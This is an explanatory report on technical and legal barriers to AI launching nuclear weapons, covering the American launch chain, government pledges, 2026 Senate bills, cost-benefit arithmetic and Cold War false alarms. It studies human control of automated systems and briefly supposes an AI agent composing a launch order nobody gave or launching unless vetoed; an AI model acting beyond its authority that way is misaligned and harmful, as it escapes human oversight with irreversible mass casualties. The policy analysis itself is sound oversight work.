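# Technical barriers against AI launching nuclear weapons, and what an absolute guarantee would require

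## How a nuclear launch is ordered and carried out

A technical barrier against AI launching nuclear weapons, or launch barrier, is a control built into nuclear equipment that stops a launch unless particular people have taken particular actions. Governments, legislators and scientists have said that no AI system should be able to launch nuclear weapons on its own, and some want engineering as well as policy to enforce this. They want to rule out an independent launch, meaning one that happens without a human deciding on it and acting to carry it out. Whether engineering can do that depends first on how launches work today and which steps machines already perform.

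*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, reports that in all known cases the national leader or leaders decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and a human chain of command passes the order to the people who launch them. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, people, networks and procedures that a state uses to warn, order and direct its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the American NC3 has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a forecast that sustaining and modernising them will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

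*The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the always/never requirement that all this equipment has to meet. The military must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, whatever the conditions, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without the president's authority. These two demands conflict, because requiring another code or another person makes a wrong launch harder but also adds something that can fail when the order is genuine.

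US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, measures the "always" requirement by the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to commit a weapon. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* notes that nobody combines this figure with the reliability of the weapons themselves, so the overall probability is unknown. For the "never" requirement, Pentagon standards call for measures that prevent anyone from deliberately arming or launching a weapon except on war orders or at the direction of competent authority.

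### The American chain, from warning to launch

The most detailed public timetable of a launch is an expert's unofficial reconstruction. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes what would happen if Russia fired long-range missiles at the United States and the president chose to retaliate before they landed.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the missile's exhaust and sends the data to warning centres |
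| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4 to 9 | Officers notify the president and dial in the advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight, and computers update the predicted targets |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president gives the order and proves their identity |
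| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon formats and transmits the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews authenticate the order, target and unlock the missiles, and send launch signals |
| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |
| 35 to 40 | American submarines begin to launch |

The process starts when infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket engines. Ground stations pass the data to STRATCOM, the Pentagon's National Military Command Center, and NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, where people quickly take over. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, lists three checks against false alarms. Analysts weigh the data against the international situation. Two sensors that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and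 radar, must confirm the event. A conference then pools any other available information.

In Blair's timetable, the radar check comes after the president's first briefing, because ground radars first detect the missiles ten to fifteen minutes after launch. Knight-Boyle (2025) notes in *All the King's Weapons* that a president under this pressure could order a launch before the radar data arrive.

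The president alone decides whether to launch. Military leaders can advise, but the president does not need their agreement or that of Congress, and neither can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Service expects doubts about legality to lead more often to further consultation, and perhaps a changed order, than to a refusal. Once the president wants to discuss strike options, the emergency conference becomes a formal decision conference run by an officer at the Pentagon command center. A military aide is always near the president with the "football", a briefcase that holds communications equipment and a book of prepared options. The president may choose one of these options, ask for a new plan if time allows, or wait.

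To give the order, the president confirms their identity to the command center with a code printed on a card known as the "biscuit". This code is what people usually mean by "the nuclear codes", but it doesn't unlock anything.

The president has about seven minutes to decide in Blair's timetable, and under ten in the estimates that the Congressional Research Service reports. A missile from Russian territory needs thirty minutes to arrive, but missiles fired from submarines near the American coast could arrive in roughly half that time, which is too little for the schedule above.

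The command center next turns the decision into an emergency action message. Knight-Boyle describes an encrypted string of reportedly about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. The crews know only what this message contains. They open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. The comparison matters because orders can be sent by mistake. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

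Five crews of two officers share control of each squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles. To carry out a launch order, each crew enters the number of the strike plan, unlocks the missiles and turns its keys together at the set time. Each crew's turn counts as one vote, and two of the five votes are enough to launch the missiles. This serves the always/never requirement, because one rogue crew cannot launch alone and the refusal or loss of three crews does not prevent a launch. The E-6B aircraft can also launch the Minuteman force if the ground control centers are out of action, so a barrier fitted only to those centers could be bypassed.

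On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer take a fire-control key from a safe, and a launch reportedly needs four people in all. The missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order. Once a land- or sea-based missile has launched, nobody can recall or disarm it.

A president can also start the process when there is no warning of an attack. The order would pass through the same steps, but without time pressure. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that in this case officers would ask why the president was calling and bring in senior advisers before going further.

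### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means launching after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands. The timetable is short to keep that option open for missiles in silos. Submarines at sea are hard to find and bombers can take off, but a missile in a silo avoids destruction only if the attack misses or the missile is launched first.

Analysts disagree about how much weight the United States puts on the option. Chambers and colleagues write that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on it for deterrence. They think a president would feel strong pressure to use it only during a massive strike on American nuclear forces, which they consider extremely unlikely. Knight-Boyle is less reassured, and argues that vulnerable silos encourage a use-it-or-lose-it mindset. Both views can be right, because a government can plan never to need the option and still design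 its warning system to provide the minutes of notice it requires. Having only minutes to act is also the best argument for giving more of the work to machines.

### Russia, the United Kingdom and China

Russia publishes more about when it might use nuclear weapons than about how the order would travel. Its official policy reserves the decision for the president and lists reliable data on a ballistic missile attack as one condition for nuclear use, which leaves room for launch on warning. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) surveys critics' allegations that both Russia and the United States already had launch-on-warning policies in practice. Outside accounts describe three command briefcases, for the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. Outsiders have to infer whether a second person must agree before an order goes out. The Soviet Union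 also built Perimeter, a partly automatic system to retaliate if an attack killed the leadership.

In the United Kingdom, the prime minister authorises nuclear use. All the weapons are submarine-launched, and one submarine is always on patrol. An attacker cannot easily find that submarine, so Britain has little reason to launch on warning. British governments have said that the submarine is normally at several days' notice to fire. Each prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The contents of the letters are secret, as is much of the procedure that links the prime minister's order to the crew. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* quotes a British promise to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" however the country uses AI in its strategic systems.

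China discloses the least about how it would order and carry out a launch. It has long pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. Analysts infer that an order would come from the Central Military Commission, the party body that Xi Jinping chairs, and they believe that for decades China stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles. The Pentagon now judges that China is moving towards launch on warning. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found it unclear whether either country had acted on that statement.

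### In, on and out of the loop

Promises of human control usually describe a person's role in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a process cannot proceed until a person acts. With a human on the loop, it proceeds unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part. One launch chain can contain more than one of these arrangements. For example, a satellite detects a rocket's heat with no human involved, while a Minuteman missile stays in its silo until officers turn their keys.

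A positive human action is an act that a person must perform for a step to happen. An officer who turns a key performs one, but an officer who lets a countdown run out when they could have cancelled it has only failed to object. In its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, Congress said that AI should not compromise "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision.

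Officials use "in the loop" more loosely. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The meaning of "executing" is fairly clear, because one can list the keys and codes, but the meaning of "informing" is not. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that a fully automated chain could run from the sensors to a confident recommendation, with the national leader at the end as the only human, and still technically satisfy the promise.

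### Three things called AI

Fixed-rule automation is the oldest kind. Programmers write the rules and the machine follows them, so the same input gives the same result each time (Messmer, 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*). Most computers in nuclear forces work this way. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's early-warning systems as semi-automated, meaning that they detect and track possible launches and human operators interpret the results. The two-vote rule for Minuteman missiles is also a fixed rule, and few people would call it AI.

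Training adjusts a vast number of a model's internal values until its outputs fit example data, and people generally cannot read those values to learn why the model gave a particular answer. Trained models can classify a signal or recommend an option, and they are being introduced first in missile warning. Agahi reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. News reports in September 2026 described a Pentagon plan for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Neither project gives a model any part in releasing a weapon.

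It is unclear how far this has gone inside NC3 itself. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, but thought it all but certain that AI would enter neighbouring systems. The answer depends largely on what counts as NC3, since the Pentagon's definition includes missile-warning sensors. In ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI*, former State Department official Chris McGuire calls the demand for "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong, because AI will greatly help warning and detection. McGuire would instead keep AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this limit covers only the first use. Once a nuclear war has begun, McGuire expects AI to make many decisions, potentially including further launches.

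An agent is a trained model connected to other software, so that it can run programs, send messages or change settings without a person approving each step. Shanahan thinks it highly likely that agents will be adopted in military operations and intelligence analysis, and warns that enforcing limits on what they do will be far harder than directing them to a task. An agent could affect a launch only through software it could reach, and the old American equipment had little of it. Knight-Boyle writes that legacy NC3 was largely invulnerable to cyberattack because it had no connection to the internet. Modernisation is changing that, as the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* requires modern systems to be able to operate on "internet-like networks".

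## What the proposals would forbid

A rule could reserve for people any of four acts between a satellite's first detection and a missile leaving its silo: informing the leader, choosing targets, deciding whether to use the weapons at all, and executing that decision. Informing means detecting a possible attack, judging whether it is real and setting out the options. Executing covers every step from composing the order to turning the keys.

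A ban on one of these acts does not cover the others. A law that only forbids AI from deciding to launch would still let it write the briefing the president relies on, pick the targets in the plan the president selects, and transmit the order.

Rules also differ in how firmly they bind. A policy statement, in which a government announces what it does or intends to do, is the weakest commitment because that government or its successor can change it. A legal ban is harder to undo because a legislature has to repeal it. But it works only through people who obey it, so it can't stop a machine that malfunctions or that an intruder controls. A technical barrier acts on the equipment itself. A proved guarantee is a technical barrier plus a demonstration that it works in every case covered by its specification, which is an exact statement of what the system must and must not do.

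### What governments have promised

In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, recommended that nuclear states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists the statements they have made since. All five nuclear powers that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises have promised some form of human control, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The Association lists none from Israel or North Korea.

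The United States, the United Kingdom and France promised in a joint working paper for the August 2022 NPT Review Conference to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 made much the same promise about the president's decisions, but it referred to a human "in the loop" instead of control and involvement. A Pentagon definition from 2012 partly clarifies that phrase by requiring a person both to select the specific targets and to authorise the attack on them. "Involvement" is a weaker requirement, since an officer who only watches a screen is involved.

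Both texts list informing and executing the decision but not making it, presumably because the drafters assumed a leader would do that.

The Trump administration renewed the promise in May 2026, in its report to that year's NPT Review Conference. The United States would keep a human in the loop, "in all cases", for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use. The 2022 sentence covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing. The new one omits those words, though the Arms Control Association treats the policy as unchanged. The 2022 wording supports a demand for a person at every critical action, although critics had noticed that a chain with the leader as its only human might technically satisfy it. The omission may only reflect tighter drafting, but it makes the promise even easier to satisfy, because one person somewhere in the warning process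 and another somewhere in the launch process would be enough.

Congress wrote its own version, the principle of "positive human actions in execution", into section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The section states American policy but doesn't make any particular use of AI unlawful. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, interprets it as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep the final authorisation.

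The statements that involve China and Russia are looser. The statement by Xi and Biden covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which leaves out informing, targeting and executing. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 calls it essential that humans "take the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control". The first requirement allows a good deal of automation, because a commander can take responsibility for what an automatic system does. Russia's report to the 2026 NPT conference, in an unofficial machine translation, gives human involvement and judgement "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with "strict oversight" by the country's highest leaders. The report doesn't single out any of the four acts.

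### What American legislators have proposed

The Pentagon can easily revise its AI policies, and it has been doing so. As Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. In June, President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons. Liang attributes the Senate's increased interest that year to unease about such changes. A statute would matter more under the new contract rule, because a vendor that must accept any lawful use can refuse only what the law forbids.

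In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck proposed a ban on using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an "autonomous weapons system that is not subject to meaningful human control". The wording appears in techyes' *Ai nuclear weapon launch ban bill markey lieu beyer buck*, a copy of a news report from that April. The bill would also have barred the use of such systems to "select or engage targets" for a nuclear launch. Autonomous systems under meaningful human control could still have taken part.

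Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, introduced in March, would bar the Department of Defense from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The Secretary of Defense could waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, after certifying that extraordinary circumstances require it and that the system goes against its commander's intent no more often than trained human operators do. The bill allows no waiver for nuclear launches, so even an AI that made fewer mistakes than launch officers could not execute a launch.

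*AI Guardrails Act*, a one-page summary from Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, justifies the ban on execution in different terms, on the basis that "the decision to launch" should stay with the president. Banning execution protects that decision only indirectly. If an AI made the decision and human crews received it as an order and turned their keys, people would have carried out the most obvious part of the execution.

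Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced in June, also covers targeting. It would bar the Department from using AI "for the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon" or to execute a launch. *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), from her office, calls this an "absolute prohibition". The prohibition is legal, so it would restrict what the Department may do without changing its equipment.

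Two other parts of Gillibrand's bill complicate the prohibition. One requires a senior official's written approval before AI is deployed for "high-consequence" uses, and it lists nuclear targeting and execution among them even though the bill bans both. The ban would probably prevail, since an approval procedure does not authorise what another section forbids, but a future Pentagon could cite the list to argue that these uses are allowed with approval. The other part exempts AI that defends military networks and weapons systems against cyberattack, so an AI agent could work inside the networks that carry launch orders if its job was to protect them.

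In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence authorisation act that would bar the military from using AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", as quoted by Liang. Slotkin had told reporters that she expected her bill to enter the committee's text, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. A nuclear ban did enter it, but the committee's language on military AI largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) had reported that their bill would stop AI from "making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon". The act forbidden to AI thus changed from executing a launch, as in Slotkin's bill, to deciding on one.

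The change is easy to miss. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) summarised the committee's measure as essentially a ban on using AI or autonomous technology "to launch nuclear weapons", which covers far more than the decision to launch. The committee also left out Gillibrand's ban on targeting.

The Senate committee sent the whole defence bill forward by 18 votes to 9, with Slotkin and Gillibrand among those opposed (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Summary*, 2026). The House committee's version told the Pentagon to update its own directive and left more of the content to the Pentagon's discretion. Liang judged it uncertain whether the Senate framework would win final passage.

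### What the Nobel laureates asked for

The most ambitious request from outside government is for a treaty. In July 2026, more than 200 people met at the Vatican, including Nobel laureates, nuclear researchers and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Clarke, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026). The meeting produced the Rome Declaration, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). The participants declared that no automated system should ever make "the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon". They called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that command and launch nuclear weapons, to preserve "meaningful human control". They also asked nuclear states to carry out fail-safe reviews, in which a state examines its own forces for ways that someone could use them by mistake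 or without authority.

The word "reckless" in that proposal implies that some integration is acceptable, but the declaration gives no way to tell which. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, called the declaration "a useful starting point" whose value depends on governments turning its principles into rules.

The table sets out the main texts in order of date. The wordings of government statements are those that the Arms Control Association quotes.

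| Text | Kind of commitment | Operative words | Acts reserved for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and French working paper, August 2022 | Policy | "human control and involvement" | Informing, executing |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Policy | "a human 'in the loop'" | Informing, executing |
| Markey-Lieu bill, 2023 | Proposed legal ban | "not subject to meaningful human control" | Choosing targets, executing |
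| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Policy | "human control over the decision" | Deciding |
| Section 1638, fiscal year 2025 | Policy written into statute | "positive human actions in execution" | Executing |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | Policy | "ultimate responsibility" | None named |
| Slotkin's bill, March 2026 | Proposed legal ban | "execution of launching or detonating" | Executing |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Policy | "informing and executing" | Informing, executing |
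| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Policy | "a decisive role" | None named |
| Gillibrand's bill, June 2026 | Proposed legal ban | "selection of targets"; "execution" | Choosing targets, executing |
| Senate committee text, June 2026 | Proposed legal ban | "decision to initiate" | Deciding |
| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | Appeal for a treaty | "final decision" | Deciding |

Only the Western policy statements require people to do any of the work of informing a launch decision, and a later administration could withdraw those statements. Legislators who want a firm rule have mostly limited it to the last steps before a launch.

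### Russia's objection to undefined terms

In December 2024 comments on a United Nations resolution about military AI, Russia accepted that human control over weapons that use AI is "an important constraint" and held that the human decision-maker is responsible for using force. But it opposed putting several popular terms into international agreements, including "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and "explainability". Russia argued that international law does not clearly define these terms, the Arms Control Association reports.

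The objection matters in practice. Suppose two states sign a treaty requiring meaningful human control. One state's missiles cannot launch until officers turn keys. The other installs a system that launches after a countdown unless an officer cancels it, and its diplomats argue that the power to cancel is meaningful control. Neither state has clearly broken the treaty, and an inspector would have no test to apply. The United States has the same problem in its own policy. The Pentagon already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, but Liang notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The Association finds no agreed definitions among the nuclear states of what AI may do in nuclear operations, and no active talks on how to enforce human control.

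The position also suits Russia, which has generally preferred to regulate military AI unilaterally. States that disliked a vague term could negotiate a definition of it, and Russia's own promise of "human involvement and judgment" is no more exact than the terms it rejects. The objection is a better argument for precise drafting than for having no agreement. Because people can argue indefinitely about whether control was meaningful, an agreement could instead require an act that somebody can check, such as two officers turning two keys.

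### Three test cases

The differences in wording matter most when an AI does part of the job, such as transmitting a valid order from the president, launching unless someone vetoes it, or picking targets for a person to approve. The next table shows whether each text, on its most natural reading, would allow each arrangement.

| Text | Transmits a valid order | Launches unless vetoed | Picks targets for approval |
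|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and French working paper | Yes, if a person takes part | Arguable | Yes, if a person takes part |
| US Nuclear Posture Review | Yes, if a person must act | No | Arguable |
| Markey-Lieu bill | Yes | Arguable | Arguable |
| Biden and Xi | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| Section 1638 | Yes, if crews still act | No | Yes |
| Chinese and Russian statements | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
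| Slotkin's bill | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Gillibrand's bill | Probably not | No | Arguable |
| Senate committee text | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rome Declaration | Yes, unless "reckless" | Arguable | Yes, unless "reckless" |

**Transmitting a valid order.** The president decides to launch, an AI composes and sends the emergency action message, and crews authenticate it and turn their keys. A ban on using AI for "execution" seems to cover this, because sending an order is ordinarily part of executing it. A Pentagon lawyer could answer that "execution of launching" means only the final release of the missile. That question does not arise under the committee's wording, because a human made the decision.

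An AI that carries the president's real launch orders could also send one the president never gave. A real order reportedly contains the codes that unlock the weapons, so an AI that composes such orders would handle much of what a convincing false one needs. A rule about who decides whether to launch would also forbid the false order, but it would not require anyone to keep the AI away from the means of sending it.

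**Launching unless vetoed** puts a human on the loop. Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills forbid it because the machine executes the launch, and the committee's text forbids it because the machine makes the decision and the person only fails to object. It also conflicts with section 1638, since failing to veto is not a positive human action.

Texts that rely on the word "control" are weaker here. A government could argue that an officer with a veto controls the system, and that Biden and Xi asked for nothing more. It could even claim to respect the Rome Declaration by saying that the final decision belonged to the officer who let the countdown run. That would be a poor argument if the officer had thirty seconds and no independent information, but the wording allows it.

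A harder case is a leader who switches the system on during a crisis and tells it to launch if certain conditions arise. The leader can then say that a human made the decision in advance and the AI only carried it out. This defence is available under a ban on AI decisions but not under a ban on AI execution. However, a ban on execution may not cover an AI that decides to launch and then orders human crews to do it. Banning both acts would close both gaps.

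The proposals also differ in which systems they cover. Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills both use a 2020 statute's definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Lawyers could dispute whether a countdown timer with fixed rules does any of those things. The committee's text covers autonomous technology as well as AI, and the Rome Declaration concerns any automated system, so both are more likely to cover such a timer.

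Slotkin's bill and the committee's text would not stop an AI from picking nuclear targets for a human to approve, and the Markey-Lieu bill would have allowed it under meaningful human control. Gillibrand's bill is harder to interpret. It bans AI for the "selection" of nuclear targets, but it also states that AI may support "analysis, prioritization, recommendations" and may not replace accountable human judgement. Its list of high-consequence uses has separate entries for nuclear target selection and "target recommendation for lethal operations", which suggests that the drafters saw a difference. If an AI presents one list and an officer approves it, the Department would call the list a recommendation, while a critic would say that the AI made the selection and the officer only signed it.

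The critic's view is consistent with the Pentagon's 2012 definition, under which a human in the loop selects the targets as well as authorising the attack. An officer who only approves a machine's choice has not selected the targets. How much this matters depends on the time available to check that choice. Planners who prepare the president's options in peacetime could spend months checking an AI's list against other evidence. In a crisis the check might last a minute, and people under pressure tend to accept what a machine proposes (automation bias).

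### Technical mechanisms

None of the proposals' operative provisions mentions a lock, a code or any other device to prevent an AI from launching nuclear weapons. They impose only a legal ban. Statutes often leave the design of equipment to the department that owns it, so the omission does not show that legislators oppose a technical barrier.

The Senate committee's general rules for autonomous weapons and military AI come closest to setting engineering requirements. Liang lists the features the committee would require, including methods for a person to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how the system selected targets. Gillibrand's bill similarly requires that the people accountable for a high-consequence system have the "practical ability to pause, override, deactivate, or terminate" it. These controls let a person stop something a machine has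 begun, whereas a launch barrier has to keep the machine from beginning until people have acted. If the operators were dead, cut off or too slow, an override would fail, but a barrier that needs their action would still prevent a launch.

The override in the Coons-Reed bill might also be temporary. A memo about the bill, which Axios obtained, described human oversight and manual override as requirements "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". The memo listed the nuclear prohibition separately.

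An earlier gathering of laureates and nuclear experts in Chicago, the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025), called for a more specific measure for nuclear forces, a "two-person rule" under which at least two people take part in any decision to use nuclear force. In the United States, this would end the president's sole authority. The rule is a procedure, but engineers could back it with equipment, much as the launch control system already requires votes from two Minuteman crews.

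Engineers could also build a device to enforce Section 1638, because a device can require "positive human actions" before a launch proceeds. They would first need to know which actions count, how many people must perform them, and where in the chain they must occur, none of which Congress specified.

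## The argument for a technical barrier and the objections to it

A launch barrier would cost money and might interfere with a genuine order, so its advocates have to explain why a legal ban is not enough. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Nobody can undo a mistaken launch, so even a small probability of one matters.
2. Machines make mistakes that people have had to catch.
3. Governments can change a policy, and people can misread or ignore one in a crisis.
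4. A barrier would take little away from deterrence, which is the ability to discourage an attack by threatening to retaliate.

Because a nuclear launch is irreversible and machines make errors, there is reason to keep a human action between any machine and a launch. Policy is a weak way to enforce this, which favors using equipment instead, and the loss of deterrence is small enough to accept.

### Nobody can undo a mistaken launch

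The damage from most automation failures can be repaired. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes, but the market recovered. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) contrasts this with the destruction from a single nuclear weapon, which nobody could fully repair. The country under attack might also retaliate before anyone could explain the error.

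Risk analysts weigh rare disasters by their expected loss, which is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. If p is the chance, in any one year, that a machine launches nuclear weapons without a human decision, and D is the number of people who would die, the expected loss is p × D deaths a year. The chance of at least one such launch in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table below assumes 100 million deaths, a plausible toll for a large exchange between the United States and Russia. It also assumes that a barrier would remove 90% of the risk and cost $1 billion a year, an illustrative price that would add about 6% to the forecast cost of American NC3.

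| Assumed chance per year | Chance over 50 years | Expected deaths per year | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 100,000 | $11,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 10,000 | $110,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 1,000 | $1.1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.005% | 100 | $11 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0005% | 10 | $110 million |

American regulators generally accept a safety measure that costs up to about $13 million for each death it prevents. By that standard, the barrier is worth building if the chance of a machine launch is one in a million a year, but not if it is one in ten million. The result depends just as much on the assumed death toll. If a mistaken launch killed one million people, the barrier would be worth building only if the chance were at least about one in 12,000 a year.

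Nobody knows which row is right. No state has launched a nuclear weapon by mistake in about 80 years, but that record is too short to rule out an annual chance of nearly 4% at the usual 95% confidence level. That record also comes from forces in which people decided whether to launch.

One can instead estimate the rate by multiplying how often serious false alarms occur by the chance that one causes a launch. UPI (2019) lists five false alarms between November 1979 and September 1983, which is more than one a year. Suppose that a serious false alarm occurs once a year, and that one in 10,000 gets past human checks and causes a launch. The annual chance of a mistaken launch is then one in 10,000. If a machine acted without human checks and launched on one alarm in ten, the annual chance would be one in ten. But those years may have had unusually many false alarms. If the five alarms were the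 only serious ones in 80 years, both results would shrink by a factor of 16.

Critics can object that this uncertainty also weakens the argument. Multiplying a large enough loss by an unknown probability makes almost any precaution look justified, as well as its opposite. A barrier might block a genuine order, and an enemy who knew this might be slightly more willing to attack. If the barrier lowered the yearly chance of a mistaken launch by one in a million but raised the yearly chance of an equally deadly attack by two in a million, it would increase the expected number of deaths.

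This objection is fair, and it means that irreversibility alone cannot justify a barrier. Whether a barrier is justified depends on how much it would weaken deterrence. But a mistaken launch cannot be undone, whereas if a barrier delays a genuine order, the people in charge can still correct the fault and launch, provided that their weapons survive. Submarines at sea would give them time to do this, although missiles in silos might not.

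### People have had to catch machines' mistakes

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers reported a large Soviet missile attack. A technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated one, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. A memo to President Jimmy Carter, published by the National Security Archive, says this part of the system worked as designed. Staff found the error by checking with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles.

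According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to call Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. Researchers have since questioned that story. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained afterwards that "false alerts of this kind are not a rare occurrence" and that officials were complacent about them.

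The next alarms came from a failing computer chip. NORAD's computers regularly sent test messages to the command centres, with zeros in the space for the number of incoming missiles. In June 1980 the chip changed some of the zeros to twos, and the command centres received what looked like reports of an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* reports that bomber crews started their engines, missile launch officers were told to stand by for orders, and an airborne command post took off from Hawaii. Within a few minutes, staff at the warning centres compared signals from several sources and concluded that the alarm was false. The Pentagon later traced the fault to the chip, which cost 46 cents.

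The first of these alarms came on 3 June, and three days later the computers produced almost the same false information. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that staff contained this one before it reached a threat assessment conference, although some bomber crews again started their engines. In a memo that Time later quoted, Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned Carter that the automated parts of the system might produce misleading indications "from time to time". Brown added that there was no chance of anyone taking irretrievable action on "ambiguous computer information", an assurance that held only because people had to decide whether to act on the computers' warnings.

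On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that the United States had launched several Minuteman missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not report the warning to his superiors as a real attack. Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

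The three cases had different causes: a person's mistake, a broken part and a sensor that misread nature. In each, someone drew on evidence or knowledge that the faulty system lacked. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would "almost certainly" have treated the 1979 tape as a real attack, since a realistic tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce. That depends on where the AI gets its data. An AI that received only the output of the computer running the tape would have had no reason to doubt it, but one connected directly to the radars might have detected that they showed nothing. Independent evidence helped people in 1979, but Petrov had less of it and relied on his idea of how a country would start a nuclear war.

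But people are also unreliable, and a person loaded the tape. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise some analysts' argument that AI could improve early warning because it can process far more data in a short time than people can, so it might produce fewer false alarms and miss fewer real attacks. If AI became more accurate than human officers, requiring a human action might seem to add a weaker check to a stronger one.

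But a launch barrier would not keep AI out of early warning. It would require a human action in addition to the machine's report, and a second check can help even if it is less accurate than the first. Suppose that a machine gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and that an officer believes one false alarm in 100. If the errors are independent, the officer will believe a false alarm on one day in 100,000. Real errors are not fully independent, because the officer's main evidence may be the machine's report and people tend to defer to machines, so the true gain would be smaller.

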